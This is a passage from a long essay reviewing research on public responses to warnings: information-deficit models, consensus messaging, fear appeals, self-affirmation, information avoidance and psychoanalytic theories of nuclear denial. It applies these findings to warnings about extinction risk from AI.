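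Numerate people did better at this. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. Numerate people in this group tended to find the right answer only when it suited their politics. Kahan's team concluded that they accepted their first impression if they liked it and did the arithmetic only if they didn't.

The result became famous, but replications have been mixed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand published theirs in 2023 as *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. If that finding is right, people may still favour results they like, but being good with numbers doesn't strengthen that tendency. Even the original pattern can be explained without political bias. Someone with good reasons to think that gun bans reduce crime might reasonably suspect a mistake in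 a table that shows the opposite.

### What happens when people learn how warming works

Ranney and Clark, in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, objected that surveys of general science literacy test the wrong knowledge. Knowing that electrons are smaller than atoms gives nobody a reason to worry about the climate. The relevant knowledge is how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Sunlight reaches the Earth mostly as visible light, and the Earth sends the energy back out as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so when people add more of them, energy leaves more slowly and the planet warms.

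Hardly anyone in a survey of 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego knew the mechanism of global warming. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, and nobody correctly described the difference between incoming and outgoing light. Yet 80% accepted that the planet was warming and 77% accepted that humans were largely responsible. Most of them must have relied on somebody's authority or on evidence other than the mechanism. Because so few people knew the mechanism, we can't tell from this survey how knowing it affects belief.

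Ranney and Clark then gave people a 400-word explanation that took under two minutes to read. In other experiments, they gave people statistics instead, asking them to guess each figure before seeing it. The table shows average acceptance of global warming on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Who took part | What they read | Before | After | Some days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80 Berkeley students** | The 400-word explanation | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
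| **38 online workers** | The 400-word explanation | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| **38 online workers** | Seven representative statistics | 6.4 | 6.8 | Not tested |
| **45 Berkeley students** | Two misleading statistics | 6.5 | 6.2 | Not tested |

The gains are small, but they took little effort. In a longer trial, 63 high-school pupils had three 15-minute lessons, and three days later their stated intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways had risen from 5.7 to 6.2 on a similar scale. Ranney and Clark acknowledge that intending to act is not the same as acting. Half of the pupils also learned six key statistics about climate change, and 34 days later they remembered roughly twice as much of the explanation as the others.

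The misleading statistics were true but selective, like the fact that the Earth cooled slightly between 1940 and 1975. They moved students at a famously liberal university away from the liberal position, which is hard to explain if people mainly protect their group's beliefs. The students also became less confident that they understood the subject. Misleading information can evidently change minds too, so someone who has heard many facts about AI may still have been misled by them.

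Ranney and Clark found no sign that conservatives resisted the explanation. Among the online workers who read it, the correlation between conservatism and change in acceptance of climate change was −0.03. But the sample was so small that the study could easily have missed a true correlation of about −0.3. Most of the gains were also measured by testing the same people before and after reading, so participants may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Ranney and Clark checked for this by not testing some students beforehand, and concluded that it was not a problem.

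Ranney and Clark presented their results as a refutation of what they call stasis theory, the view that culture dominates people's beliefs so much that scientific information is largely futile, and named Kahan as a proponent. This overstates their disagreement with him. In a Yale press release, *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), Kahan said that more information can help, provided that no group feels it would betray its own side by accepting the evidence. His survey also measured how people already differed, whereas Ranney and Clark measured what happened when people learned something new, so better-informed Americans can disagree more about climate change even though a new fact moves all of them in the same direction.

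### Do unwelcome facts backfire?

If people defend themselves strongly enough against a fact, hearing it might make them believe the opposite more firmly. Nyhan and Reifler reported this backfire effect in 2010. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them.

Wood and Porter looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), testing corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose politically divisive issues, where backfire seemed most likely, but no correction reliably produced it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. Backfire may still happen in some cases. Chinn and Hart (2023), for example, linked it to people feeling that a message about scientific consensus restricts their freedom to make up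 their own minds. But it is far too rare to explain why most people ignore a warning.

Alexander Coppock argued in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) that when people with opposing views receive the same information, both sides usually move a small distance in the direction it supports. Suppose one group starts at 3 on a ten-point scale of concern and another at 7, and an article moves each up by 0.3. The gap is still 4 points, so an observer who looked only at the gap would think the article had no effect.

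Coppock and Andrew Guess had earlier rerun a version of a 1979 experiment on the death penalty. In the original, supporters and opponents read the same mixed evidence and reported moving further apart. Coppock and Guess used a larger sample and randomly varied the evidence, and they found no such backlash.

Liberals and conservatives have not moved in parallel on AI. YouGov found worry rising among liberals but not among conservatives. But in an experiment everyone reads the same text, whereas in ordinary life people choose their news and hear different politicians comment on it. The experiments suggest that many conservatives would have become a little more concerned if they had read the same material as liberals and had not heard President Trump dismiss it, though nobody has shown this for the events of 2026.

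### Telling people that scientists agree

The closest equivalent to the *Statement on AI Risk* in climate research is the consensus message, typically a sentence saying that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Such messages are based on the gateway belief model, which holds that people who learn how widely scientists agree become more likely to believe the claim, then worry more, and then support action more.

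Telling people about a scientific consensus changes their estimate of that consensus more than it changes their own beliefs. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* pools 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Seeing one message raised people's estimates of the consensus by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their belief in the fact itself by only 0.12. If researchers paired people who had seen a message with people who hadn't, the person who had seen it would give the higher estimate of consensus in about 65 of 100 pairs and hold the stronger belief in about 53.

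In a study of 10,527 people in 27 countries, researchers tested the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message substantially corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree, but it raised their belief in climate change by at most 0.1 standard deviations. It raised their worry by about 0.05 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish confidently from zero, and it didn't directly increase support for public action.

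However, the message worked better on people who had not heard it before and on those who had most underestimated the consensus. These included people on the political right and people with less trust in climate scientists. The deficit model predicts this, since the least informed have the most to learn. If people resisted whatever threatens their side, the message should have worked less well on these groups.

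Some of the large effect on perceived consensus may be trivial. A person who has just read "97%" can repeat the number a minute later without believing it, or can give the answer the researcher seems to want. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, a preprint on this objection, concludes that the messages do correct misperceptions. *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It reports a shift in beliefs after research assistants held brief, scripted doorstep conversations with 158 Americans, though the size of the shift is uncertain with so few people.

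A consensus message can also change what people think of the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, treats such a message as evidence about the scientists' character as well as about the climate. This matters for AI warnings because a reader who suspects company heads of advertising their products learns almost nothing from the fact that they agree.

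### Consensus messages about AI

Researchers have now tried consensus messaging on AI, but to promote it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which the messages increased perceived agreement among scientists. People who perceived more agreement had more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, both of which were associated with greater support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness.

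The effect on support is less certain than it sounds because it was indirect. The experimenters randomly chose who saw a message, so they can be fairly sure that it changed perceived consensus. But they did not randomly assign how hopeful people felt, and people who already liked AI might both feel more hope and give more support, whatever they read.

The messages also worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists could work together well, and more through hope among people who were confident that they could. Efficacy usually means people's confidence in what they can do themselves, but here it means their confidence in scientists.

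These experiments show that people's views of AI respond to what they think scientists believe, at least when the message is about benefits. They don't show that a warning would work the same way, because hope is pleasant and people have no obvious reason to defend themselves against it. There is also no expert consensus on extinction risk from AI comparable to the 97% figure for climate change. Researchers such as Richards and Agüera y Arcas, who know the field well, reject the warning, so communicators could honestly say that many experts are worried, but not that nearly all of them agree.

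Ranney and Clark's method has a similar problem when applied to AI. Physicists can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light, so someone who denies global warming has to explain why adding more of the gas would make no difference. The usual accounts of how AI could destroy humanity depend on predictions about machines that don't yet exist, and experts dispute several of the steps. An explanation might still make people more concerned, but they would have better grounds for rejecting it than they have for rejecting the explanation of global warming.

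### Which version of the deficit model survives

The strong deficit model, in which people who have the facts will worry and act, is wrong. General scientific knowledge barely predicts concern about climate change. More specific messages can change what people believe scientists think without noticeably changing what they want governments to do. Most of the people surveyed in San Diego accepted human-caused warming without understanding it, so their lack of knowledge had not prevented belief.

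The findings support a weaker version of the lack-of-information explanation. Facts about a danger itself usually move people's beliefs somewhat towards the evidence, even when their politics make those facts unwelcome. This suggests that explaining the danger of AI would be worthwhile, but a short article would be unlikely to move people by more than a few tenths of a point on a nine-point scale.

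The same evidence counts against outright denial as the main form of motivated defence, because if most people denied threatening facts, these experiments should have found much more resistance. Disavowal fits the evidence better. People who disavow a fact accept it and carry on as before, which is roughly what happened in the 27-country tests. But people who felt helpless or had more urgent problems would respond the same way, so we can't distinguish these explanations by giving people more facts about the danger.

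## When frightening messages lead to action: evidence from health and climate campaigns

Frightening messages usually persuade people a little, and they work better when they suggest something useful to do. Psychologists have tested these messages, known as fear appeals, since the 1950s, mostly on health topics. Fear appeals are a better test of motivated defence than plain facts are, because an experimenter can keep the facts the same and change only how frightening they sound or whether the message offers a remedy.

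### Frightening pupils about their teeth

In an experiment published in 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave three groups of high-school pupils different versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. According to *Attitude and Opinion Change*, a journal's summary of the experiment, all three versions contained the same information about tooth decay and the same advice. The strongest version showed diseased mouths and warned that neglect could lead to cancer, paralysis or blindness. The mildest warned only of cavities. A fourth group heard a lecture about the human eye.

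A week after the lecture, Janis and Feshbach asked the pupils how they were cleaning their teeth and compared the answers with those given before it. In the group that heard the mildest version, the share of pupils who had moved towards the advice was 36 percentage points larger than the share who had moved away from it. The difference was 22 points for the middle version and only 8 for the strongest, although the strongest had worried pupils the most.

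Janis and Feshbach thought the frightened pupils had reacted defensively. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions they described, in which people avoid thinking about the subject, become hostile to the speaker, or forget the message and play down the threat. The pupils may have thought a toothbrush gave little protection against blindness, so the advice did not relieve their fear. But they may also have doubted that poor brushing makes anyone go blind, and people can reject a claim that sounds exaggerated without being defensive.

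Janis and Terwilliger (1962) later looked for resistance while people were reading. They interviewed 31 adults about smoking, then showed them a high-threat or low-threat message on a series of cards. They concluded that strong fear motivates people to develop psychological resistance to a message. However, the sample was small, and a more extreme message also gives a critical reader more to object to.

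Other researchers soon got the opposite result. Howard Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to take free tetanus shots with a high fear appeal than with a moderate one, according to *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, a 1970 marketing article that also reports several successful replications of the dental study. Boster and Mongeau, in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, called the accumulated results paradoxical because more fear produced more compliance in some experiments and less in others.

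A tetanus experiment that Leventhal published with Robert Singer and Susan Jones in 1965 suggests that people also needed help turning a vague intention into a plan. The researchers gave some students a campus map with the health centre marked on it and asked them to work out when they could go. About 28% of those students got the shot, compared with about 3% of students who had read the same warnings without the map and the planning. The more frightening warning made students more favourable to vaccination but had little effect on whether they got the shot. Instructions without a frightening message didn't work either. The students presumably knew where their health centre was, so they can't have learned much from the map.

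### The extended parallel process model

In 1992 Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, illustrates it with a campus message that warns of falls on icy pavements and recommends ice cleats, spikes that strap onto shoes.

A student who reads that message first appraises the threat by judging how bad a fall would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (her susceptibility). If she studies in Florida, she may agree that falls can be fatal but see no chance of slipping on ice. She then stops reading, and because she isn't afraid, she has nothing to defend herself against.

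If a student lives in Alaska, she accepts that the danger of falling on ice is serious and could affect her. She then considers whether cleats prevent falls (response efficacy) and whether she can find, afford and use them (self-efficacy). If she decides that they do and she can, she buys a pair. Witte called this danger control because the student deals with the ice.

Now suppose she can't afford cleats. She is still frightened and can't make the pavement safer, so she deals with her fear instead. She might decide that the university is exaggerating, get annoyed at being lectured, or put the whole subject out of her mind. This is fear control, a form of motivated defence.

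A student in Florida and a student in Alaska who can't afford cleats might both ignore advice to wear them on ice, but only the Alaskan would be doing so to control her fear. Not buying cleats isn't enough to show this, though, because an Alaskan student may believe the whole warning, lack the money and walk carefully. The test, as with AI warnings, is whether she rates the danger as greater after hearing about an affordable remedy.

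The *Statement on AI Risk* describes the most severe threat possible but suggests nothing ordinary readers can do about it. If the model is right, readers who don't feel personally at risk will ignore the statement, and those who do will tend to control their fear. Both groups would appear inactive in a survey of what people have done about AI.

### Fear appeals usually work a little

Many practitioners believe that frightening people backfires. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues tested this in *Appealing to Fear* (2015) by pooling experiments from 127 articles, with 248 samples and 27,372 participants. They compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder message or none. For each sample, they averaged whichever measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour the researchers had taken.

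| Messages compared | Average effect (standard deviations) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| **All fear appeals** | 0.29 | 248 |
| **With a statement about efficacy** | 0.43 | 92 |
| **Without one** | 0.21 | 154 |
| **Recommending a single action** | 0.43 | 82 |
| **Recommending a repeated action** | 0.21 | 166 |
| **Stressing severity and personal risk** | 0.39 | 78 |
| **Stressing severity only** | 0.23 | 125 |
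| **High fear compared with moderate fear** | −0.05 | 21 |

An effect of 0.29 means that if people who had seen the frightening message were paired at random with people who hadn't, the person who had seen it would be closer to the recommended position in about 58 of 100 pairs. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired.

The bottom row compares strong fear with moderate fear, which Janis and Feshbach found more persuasive. On average the two worked about equally well, but with so few samples the true difference could be about a third of a standard deviation in favour of moderate fear or a quarter in favour of strong fear. Janis and Feshbach may also have drawn a general lesson about fear from an unusually unpromising subject. They studied dental hygiene, which had the smallest average effect (0.06) of the ten subjects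 that Tannenbaum and colleagues compared.

The experiments behind these averages differ widely in their results. Wong and Cappella's 2009 study of anti-smoking messages, with nearly 280 people in each comparison, fits Witte's model almost perfectly. The frightening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). Wurtele and Maddux's 1987 experiment on exercise, with only 40 women in each comparison, does not fit the model. The effect was 1.42 with no efficacy message and −0.11 with a message that told the women they were capable of exercising.

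Most of the 248 samples were made up of university students, and only 71 included a measure of whether the message had frightened anyone. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24. Mentioning death did not produce the defensive pattern that terror management theory predicts.

### Why Peters, Ruiter and Kok disagreed

Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reached a less favourable conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013). They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately, in every combination, and then measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, increasing either threat or efficacy changed behaviour only when the other was high.

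An invented example shows why it matters that an experiment varies both the warning and the remedy. An experimenter gives 200 people a mild warning and 200 a strong one, and offers half of each group a remedy that works. Of the 100 people who get both the strong warning and the remedy, 40 act, compared with 20 in each of the other three groups of 100. Overall, 60 of the 200 people who get the strong warning act, compared with 40 of the 200 who get the mild one, but the stronger warning makes no difference among people who aren't offered the remedy.

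This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed messages without an efficacy statement separately and still found an effect of 0.21. But they measured efficacy only by whether the message mentioned it, and a message that doesn't mention it can still reach people with high efficacy, such as smokers who already know that quitting would help. They also counted attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. And the studies weren't randomly assigned to mention efficacy, so those that did may have differed in other ways, as Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge.

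However, six studies are very few, so one or two surprising results could change the conclusion. The dispute has continued. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

The larger body of evidence suggests that a frightening message about AI will make people slightly more likely to agree that the danger is serious, even if it offers no remedy. Peters and colleagues give more reason for caution when the aim is to get people to act, because smokers already know that quitting would help, but few readers of an AI warning know of any comparable action.

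### Attitudes change more easily than behaviour

The studies that measured behaviour are the least encouraging. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and vaccination rates did not differ between the two groups.

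*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* pooled 13 road safety studies and found a similar gap. Threatening messages clearly frightened people but had no reliable effect on their driving. Tannenbaum and colleagues' estimated effect on driving safety was also close to zero (0.11).

When they analysed behaviour separately, however, they found that messages stressing both severity and personal risk did change it. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Extinction warnings stress severity, and although the reader would be among the victims, a sentence about a "global priority" hardly sounds like a warning about her own life. This evidence suggests that such warnings will make people more concerned without leading many of them to act, even if nobody is in denial.

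### Making people feel secure before the warning

Self-affirmation experiments are the most direct test of defensiveness. They rest on the idea that people resist a health warning partly because it implies they have been foolish, and that they will resist less if they first remember something they value about themselves.

In 2000 David Sherman, Leif Nelson and Claude Steele tried this with an article linking caffeine to breast disease, similar to the one Kunda had used. They first asked some women to write about a value that mattered to them. Coffee drinkers who had done this accepted the article more readily than those who hadn't. The writing exercise did not make women who drank no coffee more accepting.

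Writing about friendship or religion doesn't teach people about caffeine, so if it makes them more likely to believe the warning, they must have doubted it partly for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The test with a remedy relies on the same logic, but its results are harder to interpret because a remedy might convey some information about the danger. Only coffee drinkers became more accepting, so the writing didn't simply make everyone more agreeable.

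Sherman and his colleagues also showed students a film about AIDS. About half of those who had affirmed a value bought condoms afterwards, compared with about a quarter of the others. The experiment was small, and Epton, Harris and colleagues found more modest average effects when they pooled 144 tests in *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015). Affirmation raised acceptance of the message by 0.17 standard deviations, intentions by 0.14 and behaviour by 0.32.

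Behaviour changed more than acceptance, which is odd if affirmation works by making people accept the message. Studies with disappointing results on behaviour may have gone unpublished, or affirmation may help people act in another way, such as by strengthening their self-control. The figure for acceptance is more relevant to motivated defence. It suggests that defensiveness is real but usually accounts for only a small part of people's doubt, unless a few minutes of writing removes only a fraction of that defensiveness.

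This design would also work for warnings about extinction, because it doesn't need a group of people who face no threat. A researcher could ask a random half of readers to affirm a value, then give everyone the same AI warning. If that half found the warning more credible, psychological defence would be part of the explanation.

A finding of no effect would be harder to interpret. Health warnings are criticisms of people's own behaviour, such as drinking too much coffee, whereas most people have done nothing to make AI dangerous. Affirmation might relieve guilt without relieving the fear of death. The test would probably work best on people who build AI or earn their living from it.

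### Choosing not to know

Fear-appeal experiments usually show participants the message directly. Outside the laboratory, people who dread a subject can avoid reading about it, so these experiments may underestimate defence by leaving out avoidance, its simplest form.

Some researchers have therefore studied whether people choose to learn bad news at all. Howell and Shepperd (2012), in *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation*, offered to tell people their risk of a disease. Fewer people refused if they had first affirmed a value they held, even when they believed the disease was untreatable.

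Researchers can't easily tell avoidance from lack of interest unless people lose something by avoiding the information. Ganguly and Tasoff offered students tests for two types of herpes virus and made them give up $10 if they refused. About 5% refused the test for the less feared type, and about 16% refused the one for the more feared type. Someone who was just uninterested would have taken the test and kept the money. This is good evidence that some people avoid frightening information, but most of the students wanted to know, or at least didn't mind knowing.

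Avoidance is far more common with Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it, a genetic test gives an almost certain answer, and no treatment stops the disease. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey found that few people at risk took the test before they had symptoms.

Declining a test can be sensible if the result would not affect any decisions. But Oster and her colleagues found that people who knew they had the gene made different decisions about matters such as retirement, while untested people planned much as if they were healthy and gave optimistic estimates of their own risk. The untested people all knew the disease ran in their family but lived as though they would not get it, which is very close to disavowal. Some may have had good reasons for not testing, such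 as protecting their insurance or enjoying the years before any symptoms.

Huntington's disease is like the threat of extinction from AI in that it is fatal and an individual can do almost nothing about it. But Huntington's is certain to strike those who carry the gene, and a test can show who does. Someone who avoids an article about AI is avoiding only an argument, which is easier to dismiss than a test result. They may also skip the article because they expect it to be tedious. To test whether fear is the reason, researchers could copy the herpes study by offering people money to read a detailed warning, then see whether those who most feared the subject were most likely to refuse.

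### A message of doom in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested a frightening message about a danger that no individual can avert. They assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message, which said that climate change was moving faster than scientists had expected, and that worrying about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors possible within a young adult's lifetime.

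Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies against it, and said whether they would share a fact about it on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task for charity. Each page had 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page completed, up to eight.

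The doom message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, and increased it even among people who doubted climate change. But it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, and it lowered policy support among people with weak or moderate belief in climate change. No intervention increased tree planting in the main analysis.

People offered to share a tip that giving up meat and dairy at two meals a day could cut food-related emissions by 60%, which is not frightening. So the doom message made people more willing to share a remedy that others might use, but less willing to spend several minutes on one themselves.

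Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the message may have made planting trees seem futile against an enormous problem. That would fit what Peters and colleagues found, that threat changes behaviour only when efficacy is high. However, the researchers had told all participants that planting trees is one of the best ways to combat climate change, and anyone could do the task, which was to find numbers on a page. Efficacy should therefore have been fairly high, and Witte's model predicts that frightened people would then work harder. Perhaps participants didn't believe what the researchers said about trees.

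A more mundane explanation is that participants were running out of patience. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest. One asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it in 2055, describing what they had done to protect the planet. Hopelessness is a poor explanation for why this task seemed to reduce tree planting, since the task also increased policy support more than any other intervention (by 2.6 points out of 100).

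When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for how long each intervention took, five of the shorter ones appeared to increase tree planting, while some of the longer ones still appeared to reduce it. The adjustment only partly corrects for the differences in length, because they did not vary length randomly. The comparison would have been fairer if the control group had read Dickens for as long as other participants read the frightening climate messages.

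The researchers also considered whether people who had shared a fact felt they had already done their part. That seems unlikely, because in every group those who were willing to share planted more trees than those who were not. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fear causes paralysis, and better evidence that a frightening message can greatly increase an action that takes one click without increasing one that takes effort.

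### When nobody can remove the danger alone

Most fear-appeal research is about dangers that people can protect themselves from by acting alone. A tetanus shot, for example, protects the person who gets it whether or not anyone else does. For dangers like this, campaigners can truthfully promise in an efficacy message that the action will keep the reader safe. AI campaigners can say only that many people acting together might change what governments and companies do, so readers also have to believe that others will join in.

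*Climate Catastrophe*, a study from New Zealand, comes closest to testing a message of this kind. It varied how frightening a message about climate change was and whether it included specific advice on what to do. The level of fear made no overall difference to people's intentions. The advice increased their intentions to take collective action, such as joining protests or signing petitions, but not their intentions to save energy at home. The perceived seriousness of climate change was also more strongly linked to intentions to act collectively than to intentions to act individually. The study measured only intentions, but its results suggest that advice about a danger can affect people even if they can't remove the danger alone.

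In a 2025 experiment with about 31,000 Americans, Danielle Goldwert and colleagues compared 17 ways of encouraging people to campaign on climate change. The most consistently effective messages emphasised what people can achieve together and how good it feels to take part. Feedback on people's own carbon footprints seems less useful. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports that it did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote it.

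It is uncertain whether these results apply to AI. Climate campaigners can point to past successes, and one intervention that Vlasceanu and colleagues tested used the restoration of the ozone layer as an example. Campaigners who warn of extinction from AI have no comparable success, and readers who expect little from government may not believe a promise that protest will work. An efficacy message that people don't believe is unlikely to reduce their fear and could make them trust the warning less.

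What a campaign asks people to do may matter as much as how it words the threat. Fear appeals have about twice the effect when they recommend a single action, so a campaign would probably do better to ask readers to contact a particular legislator before a particular vote than to stay engaged with AI policy. Judging by Leventhal's map, it may also help to include the legislator's phone number and ask readers to choose a time to call.

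## Denial and nuclear weapons in the 1980s

Psychoanalysts in the 1980s argued that people did nothing about nuclear weapons because the danger was too terrible to face. Most Americans did expect to die in any nuclear war, and very few tried to prevent one, but surveys of the time found little sign of hidden terror. The people who did act differed from everyone else mainly in how often they thought about the danger and whether they believed they could reduce it.

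Hardly anyone in the 1980s doubted that a nuclear catastrophe was possible, because the weapons existed and two of them had destroyed cities. Disbelief therefore explains less of the public's inaction than it might with AI. This makes the period a better test of whether psychological defences keep people from acting on a danger they believe is real.

### Hanna Segal's "Silence is the Real Crime"

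In December 1979 NATO decided to station American nuclear cruise missiles in Western Europe, and Britain agreed to take 160 of them. Hanna Segal, a London psychoanalyst who had trained with Melanie Klein, later co-founded a small group called International Psychoanalysts Against Nuclear Weapons. She presented her paper "Silence is the Real Crime" at its first meeting in 1985 and published it in 1987. *Splitting Atomic Minds* (Proctor, 2024) describes the paper's argument and what Segal's patients told her about nuclear war.

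Segal started from disavowal. Most people accepted that nuclear war was possible, even likely, and that few would survive it, yet they went on living "in that shadow without taking active steps to change policy". They refused to picture the end of the world and used euphemisms for the weapons.

A man might tell a friend that a nuclear war will probably kill them both one day, then go home and think no more about it. According to Segal, his mind has split. One part takes account of reality, while another, under the influence of his instincts, has detached itself from it. He also has aggressive feelings that he would rather not recognise, so he projects them onto the Soviet Union. It then seems to hold all the cruelty in the world, while his own side's missiles seem purely defensive.

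Segal drew on Klein's theory of two "positions", states of mind that adults can move between. In the paranoid-schizoid position, people rely on denial, splitting and projection. In the depressive position, which is the healthier one despite its name, they can recognise their own aggression, feel guilty about it and mourn. Segal thought that nations which dehumanised their enemies were behaving like a person who had slipped back into the paranoid-schizoid position.

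Segal believed that nuclear weapons did this more than other weapons because they threatened what she called symbolic survival. A soldier in an ordinary war can hope that his children and his country will outlive him, but a nuclear war might leave nobody to remember him. Following Freud and Klein, she also believed that everyone has a death instinct, a drive towards destruction that includes self-destruction. She argued that a bomb that can annihilate the world could make this private fantasy come true, so people find it harder to tell fantasy from reality, though a survey could not easily test that claim.

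To explain how whole societies could behave this way, Segal used the ideas of Wilfred Bion, another analyst who had trained with Klein. Bion distinguished a "work group", which deals with reality, from a "basic assumption group", which acts on a shared unconscious belief, for example that a leader will protect everyone. Segal thought that excessive anxiety produces basic assumption groups and that such groups dominated national attitudes to nuclear war. Her example was American born-again Christians who were convinced that God would use a nuclear war to create a new world. She thought they might each be sane and still form a mad group, and that they showed in an extreme form what the rest of society felt. But they could have learned the belief from a preacher, without any unconscious wish for destruction.

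Segal conceded that the comparison was an analogy and that her knowledge of individuals could not simply be applied to groups. This weakens the argument considerably, because while a person who fears nuclear war and does nothing about it may be split, a country can look split just because some citizens fear the weapons and others want more of them.

Segal wanted analysts to speak out. She took her title from Nadezhda Mandelstam, whose husband, the poet Osip Mandelstam, died in Stalin's purges. Segal thought that analysts should stay neutral with their patients, but that neutrality in public life could become a "shield of denial". In a passage quoted in Borossa's study of the psychoanalytic movement, she recalled that analysts outside Germany had been largely silent about the Nazis. She wanted her colleagues to help overcome "apathy and self-deception in others and ourselves". Even if speaking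 out reduces apathy, that wouldn't confirm her theory, because it might work by informing people or by showing them that others are worried too.

### A patient who missed the meeting

In a paper she gave in 1986, Segal described a patient, "Mrs. A", who was obsessed with nuclear war. Mrs. A complained of her passivity after she missed a meeting of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. She dreaded surviving a nuclear war more than dying in one, and even wished for a war, provided she and her child would die at once. When Segal asked about a coming break in their sessions, Mrs. A said she wished she could push a button and make the last session disappear.

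Segal concluded that Mrs. A wanted to annihilate herself and the world, and had projected this wish so that the threat seemed to come from outside. Segal reported that the interpretation brought Mrs. A lasting relief.

Proctor objects that Segal treated nuclear war in this case as little more than a metaphor for her patient's inner life. Nothing in the case suggests that Mrs. A became more active in CND after she felt relieved. This is a problem for Segal's political argument, which depends on people trying to change policy once they stop denying the danger. A patient who feels less frightened might just as easily lose interest in the subject.

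### Psychic numbing and "anti-thought"

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton reached a much wider audience than Segal with a similar idea. He had studied survivors of Hiroshima, and he used the term "psychic numbing" for a loss of feeling that protects people from horror they can't bear. He argued that people living under the threat of nuclear war had also become numb. Lifton was concerned with people who know about the danger but feel nothing, while Segal mainly looked at how people keep what they know apart from how they behave.

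The Hiroshima survivors had seen the dead and injured, so their numbness had an obvious cause. Most Americans had seen nothing like this. If they felt little, they may have numbed themselves against terror, or the danger may have seemed too remote to frighten them.

Researchers still use Lifton's term "psychic numbing", but to study other questions. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) report survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which psychic numbing increased support for nuclear strikes. This is evidence about why people might approve of using the weapons, but not about why people who fear a nuclear war do nothing to prevent one.

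In *Waking Up Someone Who Is Sleep Walking*, the psychoanalysts Gabriel and Levine recently used Segal's ideas to explain why people still neglect the nuclear threat. They write about Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971 and campaigned against nuclear weapons until he died in 2023. They take from Bion the idea that people faced with a painful reality can either bear it and think about it or destroy their capacity to know about it. Gabriel and Levine call the second response "anti-thought".

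They ask whether the public neglects Ellsberg's disclosures because it is unconsciously denying the danger. But they also describe a public that has bad information, and people who have never heard the facts aren't denying them. Ellsberg believed that governments misled people about nuclear policy, for instance by letting Americans think that only the president and the country's top military officer, acting together, could authorise an attack.

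Ellsberg's story also fits the information-deficit model better than the psychoanalytic one. In 1961 he saw a secret chart estimating that an American first strike would kill about 600 million people, and he wrote that preventing such an attack became his overriding purpose in life. Learning one new fact changed what he did, although he already worked on nuclear strategy and was much better placed to act than most people.

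Gabriel and Levine also accuse their own profession of avoidance. When a journal editor raised the nuclear threat with psychoanalysts in 2022, a few in Europe responded and none in the United States did. Analysts may have been avoiding a frightening subject, but they may equally have thought they had nothing useful to say about it.

### What Americans believed, felt and did

The social psychologist Susan Fiske tested such claims against survey evidence in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), which reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly surveys of American adults. She published a companion review the following year.

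About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Most evidently didn't believe the American officials who had tried to sound more hopeful. *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) quotes a Defense Department official who claimed that people could survive in ditches covered with doors and dirt "if there are enough shovels to go around".

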